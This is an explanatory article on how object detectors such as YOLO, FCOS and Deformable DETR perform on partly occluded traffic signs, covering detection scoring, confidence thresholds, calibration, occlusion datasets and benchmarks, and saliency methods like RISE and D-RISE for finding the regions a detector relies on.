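# How well object detectors recognise partly covered traffic signs

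## How does a detector find a sign, and how is covering measured?

Traffic-sign recognition uses a camera and software to find road signs in a street scene and identify them. It can remind drivers of the current speed limit, and autonomous cars need it to follow the rules of the road. Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund (2012), in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems*, add that road authorities can use it to check the condition of their signs. If a leafy branch hangs across the left half of a stop sign, a driver still sees half of a red octagon and the letters "OP", and brakes, but a neural network may miss the sign. Researchers call this partial occlusion, which means that something in front of the sign, or stuck to it, hides part of it from the camera. The object that hides the sign, here the branch, is called the occluder.

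### From a photograph to a list of boxes

A detector is a model that takes in a whole image and gives each object it finds a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The best-known family of detectors is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues introduced in *You Only Look Once* (2015). The first version of YOLO is the easiest to follow by hand.

The detector resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A convolutional network, which builds its features from small filters swept over the image, then produces 30 numbers for each cell. Ten of them give the position, width and height of two candidate boxes, plus an objectness score for each box that reflects whether it holds any object and how well it fits. The other 20 are class scores, one for each kind of object in the training data. During training, the network learns to detect each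 object from the cell that contains its centre, and to give an objectness of zero for cells without an object. With two boxes per cell, every image yields 98 candidate boxes, most of which lie over sky or tarmac and have scores close to zero.

The program multiplies objectness by the class score to get a final confidence score. Suppose a version trained on stop signs gives an uncovered sign an objectness of 0.8 and a stop-sign score of 0.9, for a confidence score of 0.72. With the branch in the way, both factors can drop, say to 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the confidence score to 0.24.

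A detector often draws several boxes around the same sign, and the program removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest box left. Finally, it discards every box below a confidence threshold. Ultralytics, the company behind many of the later YOLO versions, sets that threshold at 0.25 unless the user changes it, so a sign with a score of 0.24 does not appear in the output.

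A detector can miss a sign in two ways. It may put no meaningful box on the sign, or it may put a good box there but give it a score just under the threshold. A lower threshold would let the detector report the sign in the second case, but it would also produce more false alarms.

Newer versions change some of the steps. YOLOv7 still has a separate objectness number, as Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, but YOLO26 does not. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a network with two output branches. One gives 8,400 candidates, each with four box numbers and a score per class, and still needs duplicate removal. The default branch learns to match a single candidate to each object, so it can skip duplicate removal and give at most 300 detections per image. The larger models of YOLO27, which Sapkota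 and Karkee (2025) preview in a revised edition of *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, make their predictions with a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of an image to combine. All of these versions give each detected sign a box and a score, and someone still has to choose a threshold.

### Why a classifier is a different test

A classifier only names the sign in an image already cropped to that sign. Many experiments on covered signs use classifiers, even when the task is described as "detection", and a branch in front of a sign can affect a classifier and a detector differently.

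A classifier trained on 43 types of German traffic sign usually has to choose one of them, with no option for "no sign here". If it is shown the visible half of a stop sign, it gets the answer right because half an octagon and two white letters fit "stop" better than any other type, though they may be weak evidence. A detector also has to distinguish the half-sign from every red awning and brake light in the street, and weak evidence can leave the sign's score below the detection threshold.

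Covering part of a sign can also affect a classifier more than a detector. If mud covers the first digit of a speed limit, a classifier cannot distinguish 30 from 80. The detector that Riya and colleagues trained has one class for all speed limits, so it could still be correct without that digit.

A sign's size in the image also affects detection. In *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (2016), Zhu, Liang and colleagues pointed out that a typical sign might fill 0.2% of a street photograph, while in the standard classification images it fills most of the frame. Classifiers had by then reached 99.67% precision on those images, but that score was not a good guide to performance on full street scenes. On the scenes that Zhu and colleagues collected, Fast R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, found 24% of the signs in the smallest size group (up to about 32 pixels across)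 and 86% of those in the largest. Their own network, designed for small objects, found 87% of the smallest.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers compare the box a detector predicts with one that a person drew. They measure how well the two match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.67. Researchers commonly count a predicted box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

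This rule can penalise a detector for boxing only the visible part of a covered sign. If the person labelled the whole stop sign and the detector draws a tight box around the visible right half, the IoU is exactly 0.5, which barely passes. If the branch hides 60% of the width, an equally tight box gets 0.4, and the scoring records a missed sign and a false alarm even though the detector found the visible part.

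Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a set of photographs contains 100 stop signs and the detector reports 90, of which 81 are real, precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.81. Recall matters most for a sign partly covered by a branch, but estimating it reliably requires enough signs in the test set. Riya and colleagues report a recall of 1 for stop signs, but their test set had only nine. A detector that finds 72% of stop signs in general would still find all nine about one time in twenty.

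Both numbers move with the threshold, so researchers also use average precision (AP), which goes down the list of detections from the highest score to the lowest. Say there are four real signs and the detector gives four boxes, in order: correct, correct, wrong, correct. Precision is 1 when it finds the first sign, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. The average is 0.69. (The official procedure for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, reads precision off at 101 levels of recall, according to the copy of its code on Hugging Face, and gives 0.69 here as well.)

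Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. With two classes, for example, an AP of 0.69 for stop signs and 0.81 for buses gives an mAP of 0.75. Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) guide distinguishes two versions, one that accepts boxes at an IoU of 0.5 and a stricter COCO version that averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Either can mislead here. COCO has 80 classes, so a detector whose AP for stop signs fell from 0.80 to zero would lose only one point of mAP out of 100. Validation runs also typically keep almost all boxes, even those with very low scores. DagsHub lists a default score threshold of 0.001 for such runs. A covered sign with a score of 0.10 can therefore raise a detector's mAP but never appear in ordinary use.

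The labels also have gaps. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that some detectors gained mAP on the driving dataset KITTI after missing labels were added, presumably because boxes that had counted as false alarms now counted as correct. Labellers seem especially likely to skip half-hidden signs.

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often its detections are correct. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) gives the example that if a detector scores many boxes 0.2 for "pedestrian", 20% of them should hold a pedestrian. Suppose 50 detections have scores of 0.8 but only 30 are correct. Their precision is 0.6, so the scores are 0.2 too high. The usual measure sorts detections into bins by score and averages the gaps between score and precision, weighting each bin by the number of detections in it. If we add 150 detections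 with scores of 0.3, of which 45 are correct, the average gap falls to 0.05, even though the high scores are as wrong as before. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this effect of numerous low scores as a drawback of the measure. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) refines the measure by also sorting detections by properties of the box, which can reveal errors that the overall average hides.

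*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a criticism by Kuzucu and colleagues that the standard evaluation neglects objects the detector never found. For covered signs, this is a bigger problem, because a detector could miss every half-covered stop sign in a city and still be perfectly calibrated on the rest. A confidence score also doesn't estimate how much of an object is visible. In simulated clutter, *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) found correlations between score and visibility of 0.45 for one detector and 0.00 for another.

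### Three collections of signs

Most of the evidence on covered signs comes from three sets of images, and they suit different questions.

The stop sign is the only road sign among COCO's 80 object classes. Ultralytics supplies its YOLO26 detectors already trained on COCO. This makes the stop sign a convenient test object, because anyone can download a detector and test it on partly covered stop signs without training it first.

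The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a classification set. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) how they cut its 51,840 images, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of daytime video. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove towards it, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 different signs. A branch hanging over one of those signs may well appear in many of its 30 images, so they are hardly 30 independent tests. The same group also offers a detection set, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, with 900 full street images, each containing zero to six signs.

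UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page lists 7,855 labelled American signs, of 47 types, on 6,610 video frames. The frames are complete, so they can be used for detection, and the download includes tools to cut the signs out for a classifier. Some of the signs measure only 6 by 6 pixels, too small for any lettering to be legible even when nothing covers it. For comparison, Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* page gives a width of about 50 pixels for a 90 cm motorway sign seen from 30 metres away.

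### What "20% covered" can mean

None of these collections was built to measure covering in any detail. LISA records occlusion as yes or no. The Linköping set labels a sign as occluded, blurred or visible. KITTI, as *Occlusion for Free* (2026) describes it, sorts pedestrians into fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown. Some newer datasets in other fields record covering in more detail. *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026) groups computer parts by the ratio hidden, and one model's AP for boxes fell from 55.6 (out of 100) on parts less than 1% hidden to 14.2 on parts at least 60% hidden. Among the sign datasets, the one by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to this, because they outlined each sign's visible pixels by hand.

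When a study gives a percentage for covering, it may mean a share of the sign's face or of its bounding box. The most useful measure is the covered fraction, the share of the sign's face that the occluder hides. The share of the box is convenient because detectors and datasets work with boxes, but it can differ from the covered fraction because many signs don't fill their boxes. A regular octagon fills 83% of its bounding square, a circle 79%, and an upright triangle only 50% of its bounding rectangle.

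If the sign fills a fraction *f* of its box and an occluder hides a fraction *h* of the box, the covered fraction of the sign is at most *h*/*f* (or 1, if that is smaller), when the occluder lies entirely on the sign. It is at least (*h* − (1 − *f*))/*f*, or zero if that is negative, when the occluder covers the empty corners first. The table gives both values for *h* = 20%, along with a more realistic case in which a straight band of snow or mud covers the top or bottom fifth of the box.

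| Sign | Share of box filled | Possible covered fraction | Top fifth hidden | Bottom fifth hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon (stop) | 83% | 3% to 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Circle (German speed limit) | 79% | 0% to 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Triangle, point up (German warning) | 50% | 0% to 40% | 4% | 36% |
| Diamond (US warning) | 50% | 0% to 40% | 8% | 8% |

The same band of snow across the top covers 15% of a stop sign but 4% of a warning triangle, and at the bottom of the triangle it covers nine times as much as at the top. The range widens as more of the box is hidden. Hiding half the box can cover 40% to 60% of an octagon, but anywhere from none to all of a triangle. A study that compares sign shapes at equal coverage of the box is therefore partly comparing how much of each sign is hidden.

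In a cropped image, the covered share of the image can also differ from the covered share of the sign. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page specifies a border of 10% around each sign. If that border runs along all four sides, the image has 1.44 times the area of the box, and a triangular sign fills 35% of the image. Blacking out 20% of the image could then cover 58% of the sign.

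A detector's failure point is the covered fraction at which it no longer reports the sign, at a stated confidence threshold. The threshold has to be stated because the failure point depends on it. If a stop sign scores 0.9 when uncovered, 0.4 with 30% covered and 0.2 with 45% covered, the detector fails somewhere before 30% at a threshold of 0.5, but somewhere between 30% and 45% at a threshold of 0.25. The failure point also doesn't show which part of the sign is covered. Covering the letters may lower the score more than covering the same area of plain red. Researchers look for such differences with saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each region of an image contributes to the output.

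## How much can be covered before detection fails, and does the confidence score give warning?

An invented example shows how much the confidence threshold can change the point at which detection fails. Suppose someone photographs a stop sign, pastes larger and larger patches of leaves over it, and runs a detector on each version. The detector's confidence score is 0.92 with nothing covered, 0.81 with 20% of the sign covered, 0.62 with 40%, 0.41 with 60% and 0.22 with 80%.

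At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the sign when 40% of it is covered but not when 60% is. If the score falls in a straight line between those two tests, it passes 0.5 at about 51% covered. The same calculation puts the failure point at about 32% for a threshold of 0.7 and about 77% for a threshold of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.2, the detector would report the sign in all five versions. The failure points are only estimates, because the real score could cross a threshold of 0.5 anywhere between 40% and 60%.

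People choose a confidence threshold according to which mistake would be worse, missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that hides private details in street photographs. It uses a traffic-sign detector to find public signs it should leave visible, with a threshold of 0.2 to avoid missing any. A car that brakes for every stop sign it detects would need a higher threshold, because braking for a false detection could cause a rear-end collision.

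Developers also tend to set the threshold on ordinary images, in which few signs are covered. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a detector whose developers tuned a threshold for each class on data like its training data. When they tested it on driving scenes from a different dataset, most of its errors were missed objects. A threshold chosen this way doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change, and a branch in front of a sign is presumably such a change.

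Detection fails at different levels of covering for different signs, so most studies report recall at each level. If covering more of a sign never raises its confidence score, recall at 60% covered is also the share of signs for which detection fails only when more than 60% is covered.

### Recall from 0% to 80% covered

OccDet-Calib is a public benchmark for testing detectors on partly visible objects. Stop signs are one of its seven classes, alongside people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks. Its main test covers up to 80% of an object, in steps of 20 percentage points, and counts how many objects each of three detectors still finds: YOLOv8m, a medium-sized YOLO model; FCOS, another convolutional detector; and Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives their recall, and its last columns show two control tests on YOLOv8m.

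| Level | YOLOv8m | FCOS | Deformable DETR | YOLOv8m, object cut off | YOLOv8m, distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Recall falls slowly at first and then steeply. YOLOv8m loses 16 points between 0% and 60% covered, and another 21 between 60% and 80%. Even at 80%, it finds more than half as many objects as it did with nothing covered, so a typical object that it can detect uncovered is missed only when more than 80% of it is covered. The three detectors behave much alike. Deformable DETR is 4 points ahead of YOLOv8m at the start and 3 ahead at the end. The test used 1,000 objects for Deformable DETR and 2,000 for YOLOv8m, so the gap at the end could be chance.

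The control tests help to separate possible causes. A pasted object might confuse a detector just by being in the picture. The distractor test presumably checks this by putting the extra object near the target instead of on top of it, and recall hardly moves. (The number of targets drops from 500 to 460 at the higher levels, perhaps because a large distractor doesn't fit beside all of them.)

The truncation test cuts off part of the object, as the edge of a photograph would, without putting anything in front of it. Recall falls even further than when the object is covered, to 0.26 at 80% truncation, so losing part of the object is evidently enough to cause misses. Cutting may do more damage than covering because it also removes the surroundings. False alarms in this test fell from 904 to 422, which would make sense if less of the scene was left. Covering may also do less damage because something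 like a branch can leave parts of a sign visible on both sides, which show how big the sign is.

These numbers don't show how much cover would make detection fail in a car. YOLOv8m produced 7,167 boxes for the 2,000 uncovered objects, and only 1,625 counted as correct, a precision of 0.23. Some of the other boxes may contain real objects that the benchmark had not picked as targets, but a very low confidence threshold would also produce many extra boxes. The table of results doesn't list the threshold. A stricter one would lower recall at every level of cover, and recall would probably start to drop sooner.

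YOLOv8m's precision falls from 0.23 to 0.14 at 80% covered because the number of correct boxes falls by almost half, while the number of false alarms barely changes (5,542 at the start and 5,577 at the end). If the model were well calibrated throughout, the average confidence score of its boxes would also fall from 0.23 to 0.14, but counts of correct and wrong boxes can't show whether it did.

These figures also pool all seven classes, so they don't describe traffic signs alone. If one object in seven were a stop sign, the pooled recall could be 0.44 whether the detector found every stop sign or none. Stop signs could be easier to detect than the other classes because they all have the same shape and colour, or harder because they are often small in the image. The covering levels may also refer to an object's bounding box, in which case "80% covered" could mean that anywhere from 76% to 97%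 of a stop sign's face is covered.

Tests on traffic signs are smaller. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) reports that a YOLO11x model trained only on fully visible signs did badly when more than 50 to 60% of a sign was covered, which is roughly where the curves above bend. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) gives two examples from street photographs. In one, vegetation hides most of a sign in Bangladesh. YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and another variant, MHAF-YOLO, missed it, and YOLOv11 found it but gave it the wrong class. In the other, tree branches hide a German sign. YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 missed it, YOLOv11 got it wrong, and MHAF-YOLO found it with low confidence.

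The paper's new model got both signs right, but its developers presumably chose the examples to show it at its best. Two photographs are too few to measure recall. They do show that a detector can miss a covered sign, assign it the wrong class or give it a low score. Only the low score gives any warning, because a missed sign produces no output to check and a wrong class can come with a high score.

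### The pedestrian studies of 2022

Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) had already measured similar curves for pedestrians in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, running seven detectors on 820 people in 724 images, from fully visible to 99% hidden. Earlier datasets had only broad categories of occlusion, which they defined differently. A person who is 38% hidden has "low" occlusion in EuroCity Persons but "heavy" occlusion in CityPersons. Gilroy and colleagues instead estimated the hidden share of each person's body surface, using a rule that doctors apply to burns. For a sign, this corresponds to the covered fraction of its face, not of its bounding box.

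Most of the detectors made clearly fewer correct detections once more than 50% of a person was hidden. RetinaNet, the weakest overall, began to decline at about 30%. SSD and its lighter version, SSDlite, still found most people who were 60% hidden, but they also produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

One image from the study shows how much the threshold matters when comparing detectors. Faster R-CNN drew four boxes and gave the correct one a score of 0.88, while SSD drew 84 and gave the correct one about 0.2. Both detections of the pedestrian count as correct, but a threshold of 0.25 would discard SSD's. A detector that seems to work well on heavily covered objects in a test may therefore be the first to fail in a car that ignores low-scoring boxes.

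The ranking also depends on the images. CenterNet did best on the new test set, but Mask R-CNN did best when Gilroy and colleagues repeated the comparison on KITTI. People in KITTI also differ in distance and lighting, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from covering alone.

The seven detectors in that study are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Occlusion for Free*, a YOLOv8x detector trained on KITTI missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. Covering does not account for all of that difference. Among the pedestrians the detector found, the occluded ones were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2 metres for the visible ones.

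The confidence score also depends on which part of the object is covered. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) trained a small YOLO model on KITTI, then edited the test images by pasting either a brick wall over pedestrians from the waist down or a package over their upper bodies. The mean confidence score was 0.844 with nothing pasted, 0.81 with the wall and 0.704 with the package.

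A threshold applies to each detection separately, so the package can still cause misses even though the average score of 0.704 would pass any usual threshold. With the package, 8.3% of frames (about 26 of the 314 images with pedestrians) lost their detection entirely or lost more than 0.5 of its score, compared with 1.0% (about 3) for the wall. The detector also found one pedestrian it had missed before the package was added, so covering can occasionally raise a score.

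Gilroy and colleagues did a similar test, splitting their images by whether the person's head was visible. In both groups, the three detectors they checked performed worse as the hidden area grew, and the researchers concluded that the detectors did not especially depend on the head. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Henriksson and colleagues' result, because a package over the upper body hides the shoulders and arms as well as the head. Their detector had also learned from a few thousand images, many fewer than the COCO photographs used to train the detectors that Gilroy and colleagues tested.

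In *Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Occluded Object Detection*, Wu, Moemeni and colleagues designed a set of 5,970 images of bottles, cups, bowls and plates to separate the effects of how much of an object is covered and where. Some images show the objects uncovered. In the rest, they covered less than 20%, 20% to 60% or more than 60% of the object, from the left, right, top, bottom or centre. The occluder was an object of the same class, one of another class, or something else such as a towel. They photographed everything in one room under artificial light, so that changes in background or brightness could not explain a missed object.

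In the cup experiment, images with only a small central area covered were created digitally because this was hard to do with objects of similar size. On a traffic sign, a sticker can cover such an area. The experiment used 25 images for each combination, so a version for stop signs would need 375 photographs per type of occluder. That is a modest amount of work, and it could produce results for traffic signs comparable to those for cups.

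### Does a low score mean that something is hidden?

A low confidence score doesn't by itself show that a sign is partly covered, because distance, darkness or blur can lower the score as much as a branch can. Someone with the whole series of scores from the invented example could read 0.41 as "about 60% covered", but a car has no such series for a sign it has never seen before.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* tests how well the confidence score tracks visibility in Grounding DINO, OWLv2 and SAM 3, three models that detect whatever object a user names. In the main experiment, the target is a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce, placed behind a wall of 3 to 12 other food items in a simulated scene. The simulator counts the target's visible pixels, so this measure of visibility doesn't depend on any detector. At least 40 pixels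 of the target were visible in every scene with 3 items in the wall, but in only 12% of scenes with 12 items.

Grounding DINO's mean confidence score was 0.40 with both 3 and 12 items. When 12 items hid the target, it still reported the target 91% of the time, but all of its confident boxes were on other items that looked similar.

The other two models' mean scores did fall, from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2 and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3. To be useful as a warning, the score should usually be lower when the target is hidden than when it is visible. In pairs of scenes, one with the target visible and one with it hidden, OWLv2 gave the visible target the higher score 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. SAM 3 did no better than guessing, largely because most of its scores were tied at the minimum of 0.05.

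Even OWLv2's score was not much use with a practical threshold. The researchers set the threshold low enough to report the target in 95% of the scenes where it was visible. OWLv2 then also reported the target in 95% of the scenes with 12 items in front of it, and Grounding DINO did so in 85%.

Scores can also drop when nothing is hidden. When the researchers put the food items in a ring around the target without covering it, Grounding DINO's detection rate fell from 100% of scenes to about 40%. A low score may therefore mean that the scene is crowded.

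On real video, the confidence score was somewhat more informative. It averaged 0.73 for fully visible objects and 0.53 for objects whose visible area had shrunk to less than a third of its usual size. But in the 138 frames where the visible area was this small, the detector reported the object 99% of the time, and 94% of those boxes missed it. Some of these misses may be due to the scoring method, which compared each box with the visible part of the object, so a box around the full outline could count as wrong. This could help explain why the detector succeeded in only 8% of frames even in clips with no second object of the same kind.

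It is unclear how far these results apply to road signs. The effect is strongest with look-alikes, and a branch covering a stop sign does not look like one. The score of a covered sign should therefore fall more than the soup can scores did, as happened with pedestrians. But roads also have look-alikes. If a lorry hides the speed limit sign for a car's own lane, the detector may still give a high score to the sign for the next lane.

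*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that YOLO detectors kept a low calibration error in bad weather, while two-stage and transformer-based detectors had larger errors. Even if YOLO detectors are equally well calibrated on covered signs, their confidence scores can't warn a car about the signs they miss, because a sign without a box has no score.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes how researchers adjusted a detector's confidence scores so that they matched its accuracy better on foggy street scenes. The detector still located objects less well in fog than in clear weather.

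### Estimating the covering directly

A separate model can estimate how much of a sign is hidden. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Qualcomm. The system detects signs with a camera and a laser scanner and tracks them from frame to frame. It then crops the image to each tracked sign and passes the crop to a classifier, which assigns one of five levels of occlusion. The best version overall uses DINOv2, a large vision transformer, with a small set of added weights trained for this task. The table shows its results.

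| Level of occlusion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The model assigns the correct level to only 36% of the signs that people labelled as 75% occluded, and when it assigns that level, it is right 44% of the time. The three other versions that Lazar and colleagues tried also had their lowest recall at this level, between 13% and 37%. Lazar and colleagues explain that a mostly hidden sign looks much like one that is half or completely hidden, and that the labels are subjective. Precision and recall also count every error equally, although confusing 75% with 50% is much less serious than confusing it with 0%. Still, recall in OccDet-Calib fell fastest in the range that includes 75%, so a reliable estimate would matter most there.

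The model does better if it only has to decide whether a sign is occluded. It recognises 92% of occluded signs, and 93% of the signs it flags are occluded. But it also flags 26% of clear signs. These false alarms lower its precision only slightly in this test, because the figures imply that the test had nearly four occluded signs for every clear one. On most roads, a much smaller share of signs would be occluded. If 50 out of 1,000 signs were occluded, the model would flag 46 of them along with 247 clear signs, and only 16% of its warnings would be correct.

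The estimate is also available only for signs the system has already found. Lazar and colleagues want to use it to exclude heavily covered signs from detector tests, so that the results reflect the detector rather than the view. This is reasonable for comparing detectors in general, but a test without those signs can't measure how much of a sign can be covered before detection fails.

*OASIC* (2026) estimates how much of an image is covered, then picks a classifier trained for that amount of covering. It makes the estimate by mapping how unusual each part of the image looks and averaging the map. If a fifth of the image scores 0.9 for unusualness and the rest scores 0.05, the estimated occlusion is 22%. The estimate refers to the whole image, so for a triangular sign it could be far from the fraction of the sign that is covered.

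Both of these methods need a model trained to recognise occlusion or normal images. *Occlusion for Free* avoids this training by estimating the distance to a pedestrian in two ways. The first calculates the distance as *fS*/*h*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *S* is a typical person's height and *h* is the height of the detector's box in pixels. The second uses a neural network to estimate the distance to every point in the image, and takes the distance to the nearest point inside the box.

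If a parked car hides someone's legs, the detector usually still draws a box around the whole person, so the distance estimated from the box's height barely changes. But the nearest point in the box is now on the car. In one image, the two distance estimates for a visible pedestrian were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For a partly hidden pedestrian, they were 20.8 metres from height and 13.6 metres from the nearest point.

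Since *f* and *S* are the same for everyone, the method only has to multiply the nearest distance by the height of the box and look for low values. Given one fully visible pedestrian and one heavily occluded one, it picked out the occluded one 91% of the time, and 78% of the time when the occlusion was partial. This also held among pedestrians at similar distances, so distance alone doesn't explain the result. On the researchers' own recording from a small robot, however, the method worked no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

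The paper tests only pedestrians, but road signs come in standard sizes, so the estimate from height could work for them too. A lorry halfway between the car and the sign would be easy to notice. But a branch half a metre in front of a sign 30 metres away would change the nearest distance by less than 2%, far too little to stand out, and snow or stickers on the sign would not change it at all.

Henriksson and colleagues suggest another signal, which does not depend on distance. Besides their detector for whole pedestrians, they trained one for upper halves and one for lower halves. When nothing was covered, the two half-body detectors had almost the same mean score, at 0.803 and 0.801. When the package covered the upper body, the mean scores were 0.532 for the upper half and 0.766 for the lower half. When the wall covered the legs, they were 0.764 and 0.654. A large gap between the two scores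 could therefore indicate that part of the pedestrian is hidden, and which part. The same idea might work for snow on the top half of a stop sign, though it would require running extra networks. Henriksson and colleagues report only averages for this signal, and did not measure how often a gap in a single image would be a false alarm.

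## How do researchers find the parts a detector depends on?

If snow hides the top 40% of one stop sign and a bush hides the bottom 40% of another, a detector may find only one of them. A part of a sign is a critical region if covering it lowers performance much more than covering an equal area elsewhere. Researchers look for critical regions in three main ways: sliding a patch over the image, calculating gradients inside the network, and hiding random parts of the image thousands of times. All three produce a saliency map.

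The methods are easier to compare with a made-up example. Suppose a detector gives a sign a score of 0.9 when both halves are visible, 0.8 when only the top half is visible, 0.2 when only the bottom half is visible and 0 when neither is visible.

### Sliding a patch and following gradients

The simplest method, occlusion sensitivity, goes back to a 2014 paper on classifiers by Zeiler and Fergus. A program covers a small square patch of the image with a uniform colour, runs the model, records how far the score drops, then moves the patch along and repeats. With a patch half the size of the invented sign, covering the top lowers the score by 0.7 and covering the bottom lowers it by 0.1.

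The result depends on the size of the patch. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 32- and 64-pixel patches with YOLOv8 on photographs of a robot's workspace. The patches gave useful maps for the robot's gripper but none for the people beside it, presumably because they hid too little of a person to change the output. Small patches are also slow. Moving a 32-pixel patch over a 1280 by 720 image in steps of 8 pixels takes 13,659 runs of the detector. For a sign 50 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch moved in steps of 5 would need only 81 runs if it stays on the sign.

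Gradient methods are much faster because they don't cover anything. Software works backwards through the network and calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. However, a very slight change can affect the score differently from covering. If a detector is already almost certain of a stop sign, dimming the letters slightly may have no effect on the score, even if hiding them would lower it a lot.

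Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several variants of gradient-based saliency maps. Integrated Gradients addresses gradient saturation by adding up the gradients as the image goes from blank to complete. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, which gives a coarser map.

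Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. On the detector YOLOv3, it highlights every object of a similar class, so at a junction with two stop signs, the map for one would also highlight the other. *G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the feature maps by a bell-shaped weight centred on the object of interest. The method takes about half a second per object.

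### Random masks

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) hide random parts of an image and run a classifier on each masked version. They define a pixel's importance as the classifier's average score over the versions that leave that pixel visible.

If each half of the invented sign has a 50% chance of being visible, all four combinations are equally likely. The detector scores 0.8 and 0.9 in the two combinations where the top is visible, an average of 0.85. It scores 0.2 and 0.9 in the two where the bottom is visible, an average of 0.55.

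These averages make the bottom look more important than it is. A patch of sky that has no effect on the detector would still get the average of all four scores, which is 0.475. The top is 0.375 above that and the bottom only 0.075, a ratio of five to one. A RISE map is therefore useful for comparing regions, but its raw values don't mean much on their own.

The program starts with a small grid and keeps each cell with a set probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, then shifts it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would need far more samples, and it could also change the score erratically, because networks can react strongly to slight changes in pixel values.

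The number of masks matters because the averages are estimates. *GeoXplain* (2026) tested this on weather forecasting models by comparing maps from two independent sets of masks. It reports a mean correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. Someone who used too few masks could find a "critical region" that disappears when they run the program again.

### How D-RISE explains one detection

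A detector gives many boxes per image, and masking part of the image may make them move, change class or vanish. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) adapted random masking to this problem in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. Their method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs.

D-RISE first writes the detection it has to explain as a vector. The vector holds the corners of the box, an objectness of 1, and a list of class probabilities with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The detector then runs on each masked image, and D-RISE writes all the resulting candidate boxes (the "proposals") in the same form. The similarity between the target and a proposal is

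*similarity* = *IoU of the boxes* × *cosine similarity of the class probabilities* × *objectness of the proposal*.

Suppose a mask hides part of a stop sign, and one proposal overlaps the original box with an IoU of 0.8. Its class probabilities are 0.6 for "stop sign", 0.3 for one other class and 0 for the rest, so its cosine similarity is 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.89. Its objectness is 0.5, which makes its overall similarity 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.36. A second proposal has a higher objectness of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, but its IoU is only 0.3, so its overall similarity is 0.26. D-RISE takes the maximum over all proposals, so this mask gets a weight of 0.36.

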